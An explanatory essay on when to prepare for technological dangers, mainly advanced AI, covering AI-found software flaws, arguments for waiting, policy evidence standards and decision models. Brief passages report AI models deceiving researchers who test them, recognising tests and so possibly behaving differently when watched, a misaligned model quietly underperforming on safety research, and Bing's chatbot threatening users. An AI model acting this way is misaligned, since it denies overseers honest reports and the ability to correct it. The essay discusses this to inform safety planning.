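That repair work had begun in April, when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws. The company withheld it from the public and gave it to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws in that software before attackers had a similar model. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the organisations found more than ten thousand serious flaws in about a month. The slow part of software security had shifted from finding flaws to checking, reporting and repairing them.

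Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average presumably covers only finished patches. By 22 May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported, or 14%, and some had asked it to send reports more slowly.

Five months later the backlog was much larger. As of 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws of all severities and knew of 629 patches, about 12%. Even if maintainers had made all 629 patches in the seven months since April, clearing the remaining 4,458 flaws at that rate would take more than four years. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), from the security firm VulnCheck, reports only 217 findings marked as fixed.

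The four-year figure probably overstates how much needs fixing. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports without an independent check, and the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, according to VulnCheck. Some patches also go uncounted because maintainers do not announce them. Still, maintainers also have to spend time sorting real flaws from false ones.

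Companies repairing their own code have moved much faster. In three weeks, customers of an Anthropic security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws with the help of another Claude model. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to these companies not having to go through volunteer maintainers and an agreed disclosure process. AI can speed up writing a repair, but someone with authority over the code still has to accept it.

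Once a patch is released, users still have to install it. In November researchers used AI to find a serious flaw in Java, a programming language that most large American companies rely on. Oracle had already released a patch when the US cybersecurity agency CISA told organisations to apply it immediately. But they first had to search for copies of Java, including those inside other companies' applications (Greig, 2026, *CISA warns of ‘Java4Shell,’ an AI-found Java bug*), because the language was so entrenched. Slammer's victims also had a patch available.

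Governments saw the problem coming. Britain's cybersecurity agency warned organisations in May to prepare for a surge of urgent updates, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. On 10 June CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws first, because AI might shorten the time between the release of a patch and an attack. The order gives agencies three days to fix a flaw in the worst category, but CyberScoop notes that the new deadlines do not apply for the first 180 days. That period ends on 7 December, eight months after Mythos Preview appeared.

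Defenders cannot count on a head start of that length. Researchers have reproduced many of Mythos's discoveries with cheap models that anyone can download, and Australia's signals intelligence agency concluded that it is no longer safe to assume attackers will be many months behind, according to iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*. So far the damage seems limited. By 9 November, VulnCheck had identified attacks using only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws whose discovery it attributed to Anthropic. Early patching may be part of the reason, or attackers may have easier methods.

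Hurried fixes can cause damage themselves. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) counts more than 100,000 publicly disclosed software flaws by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. It also lists outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US Federal Aviation Administration within about a week, which suggest that rushed patches are breaking systems. Administrators can reduce that risk by testing every update, but known flaws then stay open for longer.

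People disagree about whether the worst has passed. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, saw signs in November that the surge of patches had peaked. Days later Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of security, predicted a far larger surge within a few months and said "there won't be enough time to patch critical infrastructure", as Hendrix and Faler record. Torvalds is well placed to judge the repairs arriving now, and Clinton probably knows more about models that are not yet public. If the next such model finds flaws that today's models miss, maintainers will have to start on them while thousands of current reports are still unresolved.

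## What is the case for waiting until a problem is visible?

People who favour waiting mostly accept that new technologies can be dangerous. They think anyone who prepares early will probably pick the wrong danger or the wrong defence, and that the same effort will achieve more once it is clear what the problem is.

### Gradual change and many suppliers

Robin Hanson makes this case for AI in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022). He argues that in broad technologies such as energy and transport, many competing suppliers have usually sold similar systems at similar prices, the systems have improved no faster than customers could find uses for them, and people have mostly dealt with problems as they appeared. Inventions can cause leaps in a narrow field, but the leaps in many narrow fields add up to fairly smooth progress in a broad one. Mental work is one of the broadest fields, so Hanson thinks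 a breakthrough that carried one team's AI far ahead of everybody else's would be very unusual in the history of innovation.

If Hanson is right, AI systems will help and harm people mainly through roles that people fill today, such as employer, supplier or soldier. Competition limits the harm in those roles, because badly treated workers can leave and armies face other armies. AI systems would also compete with one another, and people would have AI advisers. Owners also have long experience with managers who stop obeying them. If a taxi firm's scheduling AI stopped sending cars to passengers, the firm would notice and replace it. Where an AI could injure bystanders, for example by driving a car, he would rely on liability insurance.

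He adds that controlling a system has usually depended on knowing in detail how it works, which nobody knows far in advance. He also argues that people who invest their money now can pay for more analysis later. At a real return of 5% a year, $1 million grows to about $2.7 million in 20 years.

History partly supports the case for waiting. AI Impacts found that very large technological jumps are uncommon. When Szilard proposed keeping nuclear research secret in 1935, he had not yet reached uranium in his search for an element that could sustain a chain reaction, so he could not have designed a safe reactor. But his plan for secrecy did not require such details, and physicists adopted a similar one five years later.

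Hanson ends by asking why anyone who does not expect unusually large leaps should want early work on controlling AI. One answer is that a steep trend can leave too little time to build a defence, even without a leap. Investing the money while waiting also earns little when time is short. At 5%, $1 million grows to only $1.16 million in three years, which is little compensation for losing three years of work that has to be done step by step.

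Insurance is the weakest part of the argument when the harm is a global catastrophe. Suppose an AI company worth $1 trillion causes an accident that kills 10 million people. If each death counts as a loss of $10 million, a little less than the figure American agencies use when they assess safety rules, the total is $100 trillion. The company could pay at most 1% of that. No insurer could cover the rest, which is close to a year's output of the world economy. The prospect of being sued would therefore give the company far too little reason to be careful.

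Hanson's argument also gets weaker as AI develops. In 2022, he wrote that people had only vague ideas of what a much more important AI would look like, and that no existing system seemed remotely inclined to mount a coup. Since then, models have deceived the researchers testing them, though mostly in contrived settings, and researchers can study those models directly. Someone who followed Hanson's advice to wait for details would now have good reason to start some of the work.

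### Resilience instead of prediction

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), Aaron Wildavsky made a broader case about technology in general. He contrasted anticipation with resilience. Anticipation means predicting dangers and preventing them before they do damage, usually through a central authority, as when a government forbids the sale of a drug. Resilience means coping with dangers after they appear. His example was a biomedical industry that can create new drugs for new diseases.

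He preferred resilience because people cannot tell which of many imagined dangers will turn out to be real. Suppose experts list 100 dangers and expect five of them to materialise, but can't say which five. If a specific defence against each costs $1 billion, preparing for all of them costs $100 billion, and $95 billion of that is wasted. A society that kept the money could spend $20 billion on each of the five when it appeared.

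In the chapter *Anticipation Versus Resilience*, Wildavsky argues that anticipation is preferable only if people know what will happen, when, how and how much, and then act on that knowledge. Few warnings about technology meet these conditions. In 1974 Molina and Rowland understood how CFCs could destroy ozone, but nobody foresaw that the worst loss would be over Antarctica.

Wildavsky also believed that preventing every error makes a society more fragile, because people learn to cope with surprises by taking small risks. A few days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Wildavsky (1979) denied in *Trial Without Error* that the accident had refuted his thesis that "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All".

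Another of his slogans was "Richer is safer". In a passage that *Carrying the Fire* quotes, he compares the Los Angeles earthquake of 1971, which killed few people, with a slightly weaker one in Managua the next year, which he says killed tens of thousands. Most estimates for Managua are between 4,000 and 11,000, but the contrast is still very large. But wealth was not the only difference. Since 1933, California had required most new buildings to withstand some sideways shaking, and a building code is a clear case of anticipation.

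In *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, the sociologist James Short (1990) accepted much of the argument but thought Wildavsky took it too far. He pointed out that scientists discovered many supposedly new hazards by looking for them, and that governments helped by monitoring public health more actively than Wildavsky would have liked. Wildavsky relied on backup systems and competing firms to contain failures, which works only if they fail independently. If each of three safeguards fails 10% of the time, all three will fail together 0.1% of the time when the failures are independent, and up to 10% of the time when they share a cause. Short's most serious objection was that environmental damage might become irreversible. Wildavsky himself had made an exception for such cases in 1978.

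Resilience also takes preparation. The COVID-19 vaccines were a success for resilience in Wildavsky's sense, because companies designed them after the virus appeared, but they depended on three decades of earlier research. His argument is therefore a good reason to delay choosing specific defences, but a much weaker one for delaying the laboratories, stockpiles and expertise that would help against many dangers.

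### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply a similar idea to AI in the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades. They argue that even when new AI methods are invented quickly, turning them into useful products is slow, and so is people's adoption of those products. Factories gained little productivity from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it was used in only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

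Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how far developers could extend each round of trials. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same caution to protect people from badly misaligned AI. They argue that if an organisation sent a robot to buy paperclips as quickly as possible and found that it ignored traffic laws, it would shut the robot down long before trusting it with anything important.

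"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the matter. It compares this risk to that of the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Within weeks, further observations ruled the impact out. The comparison is fair up to a point, but the astronomers had seven years before the possible impact and a reliable way to get the answer, whereas research on misalignment might settle the question only after it was too late to act.

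Slow adoption also gives no protection from an AI company that uses a new model for its own research. Such a company doesn't have to persuade hospitals or redesign factories, and METR thinks AI is probably already speeding up this research. Testing a system in low-stakes settings first is a good safeguard if the system behaves the same way when the stakes rise. That assumption is less safe than it was in 2025, because models now recognise tests more often. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but argues that this doesn't make AI continuous with past technologies.

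Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to prepare in the meantime by building early-warning systems, funding research on risks, protecting whistleblowers and requiring companies to report failures. These measures would be useful whether or not AI turns out to be a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose nonproliferation, meaning attempts to keep powerful models in a few hands, because such controls erode as training gets cheaper and leave people unprepared when the controls fail.

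A year later, the two answered the journalist Derek Thompson, who agreed with them about jobs but not about dangers. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight Institute, 2026), they concede that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. They are still confident about misuse because, they argue, defenders can use the same tools. They note that automatic programs for finding software flaws outperformed people for years and anyone could download them, yet defenders gained because they had better access to their own systems.

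The many software flaws that AI found in 2026 fit this account only in part. Companies repaired their own code quickly, but by November volunteer maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them. Kapoor and Narayanan say that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk, and admit that American governments have invested too little in resilience. This underinvestment is a serious problem for their position, which relies on resilience to make the spread of dangerous capabilities tolerable.

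They also describe three features that make a government intervention extraordinary. Such an intervention restricts people because of harms that have not yet happened, burdens companies that are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal procedures. Weeks later, the US Commerce Department issued an order to Anthropic that had all three features. A government that has not prepared can still act at the last moment, but it is more likely to use measures like these, so people who dislike them have a reason to support some early preparation.

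### Google DeepMind's middle position

Shah and colleagues recommend acting early on the worst harms from AI, but waiting to address most others until they appear. They call the waiting strategy "observe and mitigate". Developers release a technology to more and more people, look for problems through monitoring, incident reports and rewards for finding bugs, and then add safety measures aimed at what went wrong. They warn that premature rules can do more harm than good, and cite the deregulation of American airlines, which brought large economic benefits without making flying less safe.

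Shah and colleagues reject waiting until a problem is visible when the harm could significantly damage humanity. Physicists on the Manhattan Project who wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere could not test this by setting one off, so they ruled it out by calculation. Shah and colleagues do not extend their objection to fatal car crashes, because these happen regularly, and they leave it to society to decide where to draw the line between the two cases.

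Even some severe risks can wait, in their view, if they depend on abilities that nobody can yet see how AI would acquire. Safety researchers will find it much easier to design a defence once they know how the ability arises, and they may find that no defence is necessary. The rule relies on approximate continuity and on safety research speeding up along with the rest of AI research. In April 2025, Shah and colleagues deferred at least four problems:

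| Deferred problem | Reason for deferring it |
|---|---|
| Goal drift, in which a model learns so much while in use that its aims change | Models seemed far too weak at learning new concepts after training |
| An AI system editing its own weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour | AI systems would probably do the same kinds of research as people for the foreseeable future |
| AI speeding up capability research much more than safety research | The right remedy depends on what future systems are good at |
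| Superintelligence | Nobody knows what new abilities it would have |

The plan leaves out gradual disempowerment for a different reason: addressing it requires new norms or institutions more than technical work by a developer.

The judgement about goal drift was already losing support when they published it. They had based it partly on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. Four months earlier, OpenAI's o3 model had scored 75.7% on it, and 87.5% with much more computing power. Those scores remove one reason for thinking that models cannot learn much after training, though they do not show that a model's aims will change. The judgement about weights has held up better. In June 2025 Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT had a language model write its own training material, then trained it on that material, which changed its weights. They still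 used an ordinary training method, which is far from a system rewriting itself directly.

The third deferral looks more doubtful. Shah and colleagues expected AI to help safety and capability research about equally, because both involve writing code, running experiments and preparing data. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, which is central to safety work, its staff found none of the results useful. Models do best on work that a computer can score, which may favor capability research, where the goal is often to improve a number such as pretraining loss.

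Faster progress also shortens the time between foreseeing an ability and having to deal with it. Suppose developers can foresee abilities that are five doublings of the time horizon away. At seven months per doubling, the rate METR reported in March 2025, they have 35 months, so a two-year safety project finishes 11 months early. At the present 3.6 months per doubling, they have 18 months, and the same project finishes six months late. The project would finish on time if AI made the work a third faster, which is plausible for software but not for legislation. Waiting to prepare for superintelligence was therefore easier to defend in 2025 than it is now, even if progress has been smooth.

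### Leaving the work to more capable AI

Some people would leave much more to future AI than DeepMind does. If AI systems will soon do research ten times as fast as people, a problem that would take people ten years will take the AI systems one, and a year of human work today will save them little more than a month. These systems would also know the details that Hanson wants to wait for.

How much of the work people can safely leave to AI researchers depends on how long after them the danger arrives. If it arrives two years later, they can solve the ten-year problem with a year to spare. If it arrives six months later, they can do only five years' worth of the work, and people will need to have done the other five already.

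In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse examine which problems can wait. They expect AI that can substitute for human researchers to produce a century of technological progress in a decade. At ten times the historical pace, the bombing of Hiroshima would have come seven and a half months after a French paper on nuclear fission. According to Forethought's *Our research*, the resulting challenges include new weapons of mass destruction, dictatorships that rely on AI, and a race to claim resources in space.

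People can leave a challenge until later if it will arise only after very capable AI can help, and if waiting does no harm. MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons why waiting can do harm. The first decisions about a new question, such as whether digital minds have rights, may set a precedent. Some measures take a long time to have an effect. And people may agree on fair rules more easily before they know who will gain from them, which is a reason to settle property claims in space before any country or company can enforce its own.

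The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 supports that last point, because it shows that an early agreement can last and still leave out the question that later matters most. Governments agreed not to claim territory on the Moon two years before anybody landed there, and the treaty is still in force. But it left unclear whether a company may own what it mines, and in 2015 the United States passed a law allowing American companies to do so.

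MacAskill and Moorhouse add that people can work now to get useful help from AI sooner, improve that help and widen access to it. If only one government or company has the best AI adviser, leaving a problem to AI means, in practice, leaving it to that government or company.

Making sure that the first AI systems able to do research are safe is the clearest example of work that cannot wait for those systems to help. Shah and colleagues hope that each generation of AI, once aligned, will help to align the next, but they note that this works only if the first generation is trying to help. Monitoring and access controls might stop a misaligned model from doing severe damage, but they would not make it do its best at alignment research, and people might be unable to tell that its results were subtly wrong.

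### How much evidence should policy require?

Governments face the same choice about timing when they write rules. The first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, called it the evidence dilemma. If governments act early on limited evidence, their measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait for stronger evidence, society may be unprepared, or it may even be too late to protect it, for example because AI capabilities have leapt ahead.

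Several people answered that policy should follow the evidence. When Governor Newsom vetoed California's stricter AI bill in 2024, he said that rules must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Rishi Bommasani, Narayanan and 15 others wrote that year that policies that involve a heavy commitment should meet a high standard of evidence. This is sensible for any single rule, since a government does harm when it bans a useful product because of a mistaken theory.

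Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that a high standard of evidence can delay the evidence. Companies hold much of it and have little reason to publish it. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never publicly reported the cause. Lawyers also commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because opponents could use the documents in court.

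A clean record can mislead as well. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it broke apart in 1986, and engineers discounted warnings partly because of those successes. Nine successes in a row are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a failure rate as high as 28%. Casper and colleagues add that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies spent decades calling for more research as a way to avoid regulation. They also point out that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had undisclosed ties to industry. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't make the article's reasoning wrong.

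Their solution depends on separating two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, and process rules limit how they do it. For food, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Knowing too little about an ingredient can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to require labels sooner. Casper and colleagues list 15 aims for process rules on AI, including registering advanced models, paying for independent risk assessments, reporting incidents and documenting how to shut a system down. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully met nine of the 15 and the United States one.

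Critics might say this is the first step towards heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that it could be, but answer that what the reports revealed would still have to persuade legislators. They also grant that documentation can burden developers, but expect it to be far less of a burden than substantive rules, partly because leading companies have already promised to carry out risk assessments. This is convincing for registering a model, which takes little effort. A thorough outside assessment is more demanding, because it takes skilled people weeks and few people can do it well.

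The two sides have since moved closer. A year after his veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which consists mostly of process rules, and Narayanan and Kapoor support similar measures. The two sides still disagree about what governments should do before the reports show serious harm. None of the 15 aims directly requires anyone to build a defence, so a country could meet all of them and still find out about a danger too late to respond.

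## When is it worth paying for preparation before the evidence is in?

Preparing for a danger that may not be real is a kind of insurance. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how likely the danger is, how much harm it would do, and how reliably people would get a warning if they waited.

### A simple model of acting or waiting

Suppose a defence costs C if people build it now. If they wait, they pay nothing unless the danger turns out to be real, which has probability p. If it is real, an adequate warning comes with probability w, and they build the defence in a hurry at a higher cost, C′. Otherwise they suffer a loss, L. On average, waiting costs

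p[w · C′ + (1 − w) · L].

Take a defence that costs 1 now and 3 in a hurry, a loss of 1,000, and a 2% chance that the danger is real. Waiting is cheaper only if

0.02 × [3w + 1,000(1 − w)] < 1,

which means that w must be more than about 95%. If the warning is 80% reliable, waiting costs about four times as much as acting now, even though the early defence will turn out to be unnecessary 98% of the time.

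A reliability of 95% is hard to reach. The warning is adequate only if a sign appears, people accept it, and they finish the defence in time. If each of these has a 98% chance, w is only about 94%. Astronomers may achieve that reliability with large asteroids, but hardly anyone else can claim to.

The required reliability depends heavily on p:

| Chance that the danger is real | Waiting is cheaper if the warning is more reliable than |
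|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.2% | 50% |
| 1% | 90% |
| 2% | 95% |
| 10% | 99.3% |
| Over 33% | Acting now is always cheaper |

The cost of hurrying matters much less. If the late defence cost 30 instead of 3, the required reliability at p = 2% would rise only from 95% to 98%.

So far the model assumes that an early defence will work. Suppose it has only a chance e of being the right one, and that if it fails, people are back where they would have been if they had waited. Acting early then pays if

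e · p[w · C′ + (1 − w) · L] > C.

In the same example, if e is 50%, waiting is cheaper once the warning is more than 90% reliable. If e is below 5%, waiting is cheaper even if no warning ever comes. Hanson and Wildavsky both worry that people who prepare early will build the wrong thing, and e measures how serious that worry is.

When nobody knows what to build, people can still spend money on making the warning more reliable. Raising its reliability from 80% to 90% halves the cost of waiting, from about 4 to about 2. A monitoring system that achieved this and cost 0.1 would save about twenty times its price.

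### Why option value can favour either side

Waiting can save money in this model because people learn whether the danger is real before they pay. Economists use the term "option value" for the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher introduced a version of the idea for decisions about developing wild land. The economist Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year.

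The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains the value of waiting for information with a forest that a country could turn into farmland. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the farmland is worth 100. The forest has a 40% chance of containing valuable genetic material, which would make it worth 200. Otherwise it is worth 20, so its average value is 92, and a country that had to decide today would clear it. But suppose scientists can settle the question within a year, and a year's delay costs 5 in lost crops. The country would then keep the forest if it has the genetic material (200) and clear it if it doesn't (95), for an average of 137, which is 37 more than it would get by clearing the forest now.

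This argument favours caution in the case of the forest, but spending money on a defence is also irreversible. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, points out that in environmental policy both acting and waiting usually have irreversible consequences. A power company that installs equipment to clean its smoke can't get its money back if the smoke turns out to be harmless, which is a reason to wait. But there is also a reason to act, because nobody can quickly remove the smoke if it turns out to be worse than expected and stays in the air for decades.

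Which effect is larger depends on the kind of harm. In several climate models that Pindyck reviews, including his own, the sunk cost of cutting emissions mattered more, so uncertainty was a reason to start with smaller cuts. In one of them, warming built up so slowly that people could always change course later. These models left out catastrophes. In a 1994 model by Harry Clarke and William Reed that included one, people should pollute less now if the probability of catastrophe rose steeply enough with pollution, but more if that probability was fixed, since holding back would not protect them.

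In the slower models, waiting was attractive because people could correct course later. A sudden and permanent catastrophe removes that chance. Waiting has option value only if people learn something useful before they have to decide. If the first decisive evidence of a danger would be the catastrophe itself, they gain nothing by waiting for that evidence.

Some preparations are more reversible than others. A spacecraft built to deflect a comet has few other uses, whereas an epidemiologist who trained to study one virus can switch to another. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* makes the general point that reversibility is a matter of degree. People who are unsure which danger is real should therefore prefer preparations they can redirect.

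### Which work to do first

Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, applies similar reasoning to people's working time. His main reason for delay is nearsightedness, meaning that more distant problems are harder to see clearly and work on well. He imagines somebody who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer. She might then find that AI was not the biggest risk, that she had worked on the wrong part of it, that ordinary AI researchers would have done the same work anyway, or that she should have worked on policy. Any of these findings would mean that e in the model above was low.

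Other considerations favour starting early. Correcting a movement's direction, which Ord calls course setting, prevents more wasted effort the sooner it happens. Self-improvement, such as getting a degree or making an organisation run better, brings benefits for longer if it happens early. Growth can multiply the effort available later, and Ord thought that one early hour spent recruiting people might well produce a hundred hours of work. Some steps must also be done one after another (serial depth), which is a reason to begin the longest tasks soon.

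Ord guessed that specific research done in 2014 might have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, while work to expand the effort or set its direction might be worth ten times as much if done early. He therefore recommended concentrating on expansion and direction for about a decade and leaving most specialist research until afterwards. He made exceptions for research that would show whether a risk was credible or would give the subject academic standing. One reader replied that people who only talk about doing research will mostly attract others who like talking about it.

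### Cotton-Barratt's comparison of early and late AI

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) gave a reason to do more specific work immediately. If roughly human-level AI arrived soon, only people already working on safety could help, whereas if it arrived late, many others would have time to join in. Extra work would therefore make more difference if AI arrived soon.

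The argument relies on an assumption about problems of unknown difficulty, that each doubling of the total effort adds about the same amount to the chance of success. One extra year of work then matters ten times as much when the total will be 100 years as when it will be 1,000. If S stands for AI arriving soon, within 20 years of 2015, and L for AI arriving in the 50 years after that, the relative value of a little extra work is

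v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S).

Here p is the probability of each case, n is how useful present work would be after allowing for nearsightedness, and r is the total effort people will have put in before they need the solution. Cotton-Barratt collected eight estimates of the first ratio and five of each of the others from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The last row is for a second model.

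| Ratio | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, p(S)/p(L) | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
| Usefulness of present work, n(S)/n(L) | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
| Total effort, r(L)/r(S) | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |
| Effort up to 2015, h(L)/h(S) | 3 | 1 to 10 |

Multiplying the medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 ≈ 3.3, so work aimed at early AI was about three times as valuable as work aimed at later AI, even though early AI was much less likely.

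The second model assumes that work attracts more work, so both fields grow exponentially. Making a field 1% bigger today leaves it 1% bigger for good, and the benefit is the same whenever AI arrives. A 1% increase takes less work in the field where people have done less so far, so the formula becomes p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S), or 0.22 × 3 ≈ 0.66. Under this model, work on late AI is about one and a half times as valuable as work on early AI.

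Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between these two results, and concluded only that early AI probably deserved more attention. That caution was wise, because multiplying the lowest estimates in the first model gives about 0.1, while multiplying the highest gives about 150. Cotton-Barratt also saw a psychological reason for neglect. Preparing for an event with a 1% chance will look foolish 99% of the time, and few people want to spend twenty years on work like that.

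### How those assumptions look in 2026

Ord took his dates from a survey of 174 experts, whose median estimate for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. The best-known researchers among them said 2050. Cotton-Barratt's median ratio of 0.22 implies that, if such AI came within 70 years, it had only an 18% chance of coming by 2035.

Those dates are still in the future, so they can't be proved wrong yet. But public models can now complete software tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours, and 18% looks too low. If AI were as likely to arrive by 2035 as in the following fifty years, the ratio would be 1. With the other medians unchanged, work on early AI would have been 15 times as valuable in the first model and three times as valuable in the second. In the second model, early AI becomes the better focus once its share of the probability passes 25%.

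Ord was right about nearsightedness. Researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, only in 2017, so nobody in 2014 could have tested a safety method on one. His timetable has held up less well. If most specialist research started around 2024, it would have 16 years if human-level AI arrived in 2040, but only six if it arrived in 2030.

Funders also had to choose between spending now and saving. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, calculated that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital on AI risk each year, and up to 35% if AGI was likely by about 2030 and hard to make safe. The actual rate was at most 3%. The recommended rates depend on many guesses, but anyone who, like Hanson, would invest now and pay for research later runs some risk of losing the money first. Cook and Corlouer had named the FTX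 Foundation as one of the crucial funders, and the FTX cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt less than three weeks after they published.

Cook and Corlouer also added a reliable last-minute warning that AGI was coming to their model. Six months of warning raised their measure of success by 36%, and a year raised it by 56%. With a warning to come, funders in the model did best by spending more beforehand than they would have without one. A plausible reason is that emergency money achieves more when there is already research to build on.

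### Waiting for the real system

Bostrom offers a more recent version of the argument for nearsightedness. He expects only moderate progress on safety until developers have a system capable of AGI. Researchers could then study the actual system and use it to help them, so he expects very fast progress for some weeks or months and fairly fast progress for about another year. Under many assumptions, his model recommends reaching that point quickly and then pausing before full deployment. This works only if people can pause at that point and the system is not yet dangerous to study.

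In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan works out when such a pause should start. The scenario is based on judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and covers the 18 months between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that beats top experts at virtually every mental task. In this scenario, the probability of catastrophe during those 18 months is 75% without a pause.

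If the company then resumes its original path, a short pause reduces the accumulated risk, per month, by

m · A − w.

In this formula, m is the share of later risk that a month's safety research removes, A is the risk still ahead, and w is now the monthly risk from keeping the present model in operation. At the start of the period, mA − w is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 ≈ 0.117. Later, the present model is more dangerous and less of the risk lies ahead, so by about month 16 pausing does more harm than good.

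Waiting could still make sense if stronger models made safety research more productive, or if early findings became obsolete. Gan tests both for a 12-month pause that moves computing power into safety research:

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start | Risk reduction if started at once | Risk reduction at best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
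| Unchanged | 100% | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Tripled | 100% | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Unchanged | 50% | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Tripled | 50% | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Waiting helps noticeably only when both conditions hold, and even then it adds three percentage points. The exact figures deserve little weight, because nobody has measured how much risk a month of safety research removes, and Gan chose the rate to match another of the group's guesses. But the comparison shows that nearsightedness alone may not justify much delay when most of the danger comes in the last few months.

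### Learning about a technology while adopting it

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) uses an economic model to examine how quickly society should adopt a technology that may turn out to be harmful. The technology raises economic growth and can spread to every industry, but it may have a disastrous flaw, and some industries that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that it is safe.

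In the paper's example, there is a 20% chance that the flaw exists, and if it does, the disaster comes after 20 years on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability of a flaw falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. The best policy is to adopt the technology first in the industries where a disaster would do the least harm, and to speed up adoption later. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8.

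A more capable technology can be worth adopting more slowly, because it does more damage when it goes wrong and, if growth is fast, a short delay takes away only a small part of the long-run benefit. If the damage is small compared with what the technology produces, a more capable technology should be adopted faster. In both cases, companies that don't suffer all the damage from a disaster will adopt too quickly, so Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing the technology or temporarily banning it from the riskiest industries.

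A quiet period is less reassuring if the danger comes from abilities that the technology doesn't have yet. In the model, a flawed technology is equally likely to cause its disaster in any year. But if AI becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable, twenty years without a disaster from weak systems would be much weaker evidence that strong ones are safe.

Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, reaches a different conclusion by assuming that people discover harms only by using the technology. Suppose it brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, has a 30% chance of also doing damage of 4 in each, and people value the second period at 90% of the first. Using it fully in the first period loses 0.2 on average (1 − 0.3 × 4), but reveals whether it is harmful, so people can stop if it is. The 70% chance that it is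 safe to continue adds 0.63 (0.7 × 0.9 × 1). The total is +0.43, so they should adopt it at once. If they could never stop using it, adopting it would lose about 0.4 on average, and they should not adopt it at all.

The disagreement about whether people can learn by waiting or must act to learn is old. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) noted in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher had assumed that information arrives with time, whether or not anybody develops the land. Each assumption suits some harms. Schools probably can't find out how AI affects their pupils without trying it, and most could stop using it. For a possible global catastrophe, Gans's argument supports trials only if they can reveal the danger at a scale from which people can recover.

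### Too many dangers to prepare for

Preparation can be worth paying for even when most of it would be wasted, although people can imagine far more dangers than they can afford to prepare for. In the earlier example, five of 100 possible dangers are real, and preparing for all 100 costs $100 billion. If a late defence costs $20 billion, 10% of warnings fail, and each failure costs $1 trillion, waiting costs $590 billion on average.

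The objection is much more convincing when the dangers are less likely. With the costs in the first example and a warning that is 90% reliable, an early defence is worth preparing only if the danger has at least about a 1% chance of being real. If there are 1,000 dangers with a 0.01% chance each, preparing for all of them costs 1,000 and saves about 10 on average. Under this model, early preparation is therefore not worthwhile for most of the dangers that people can imagine.

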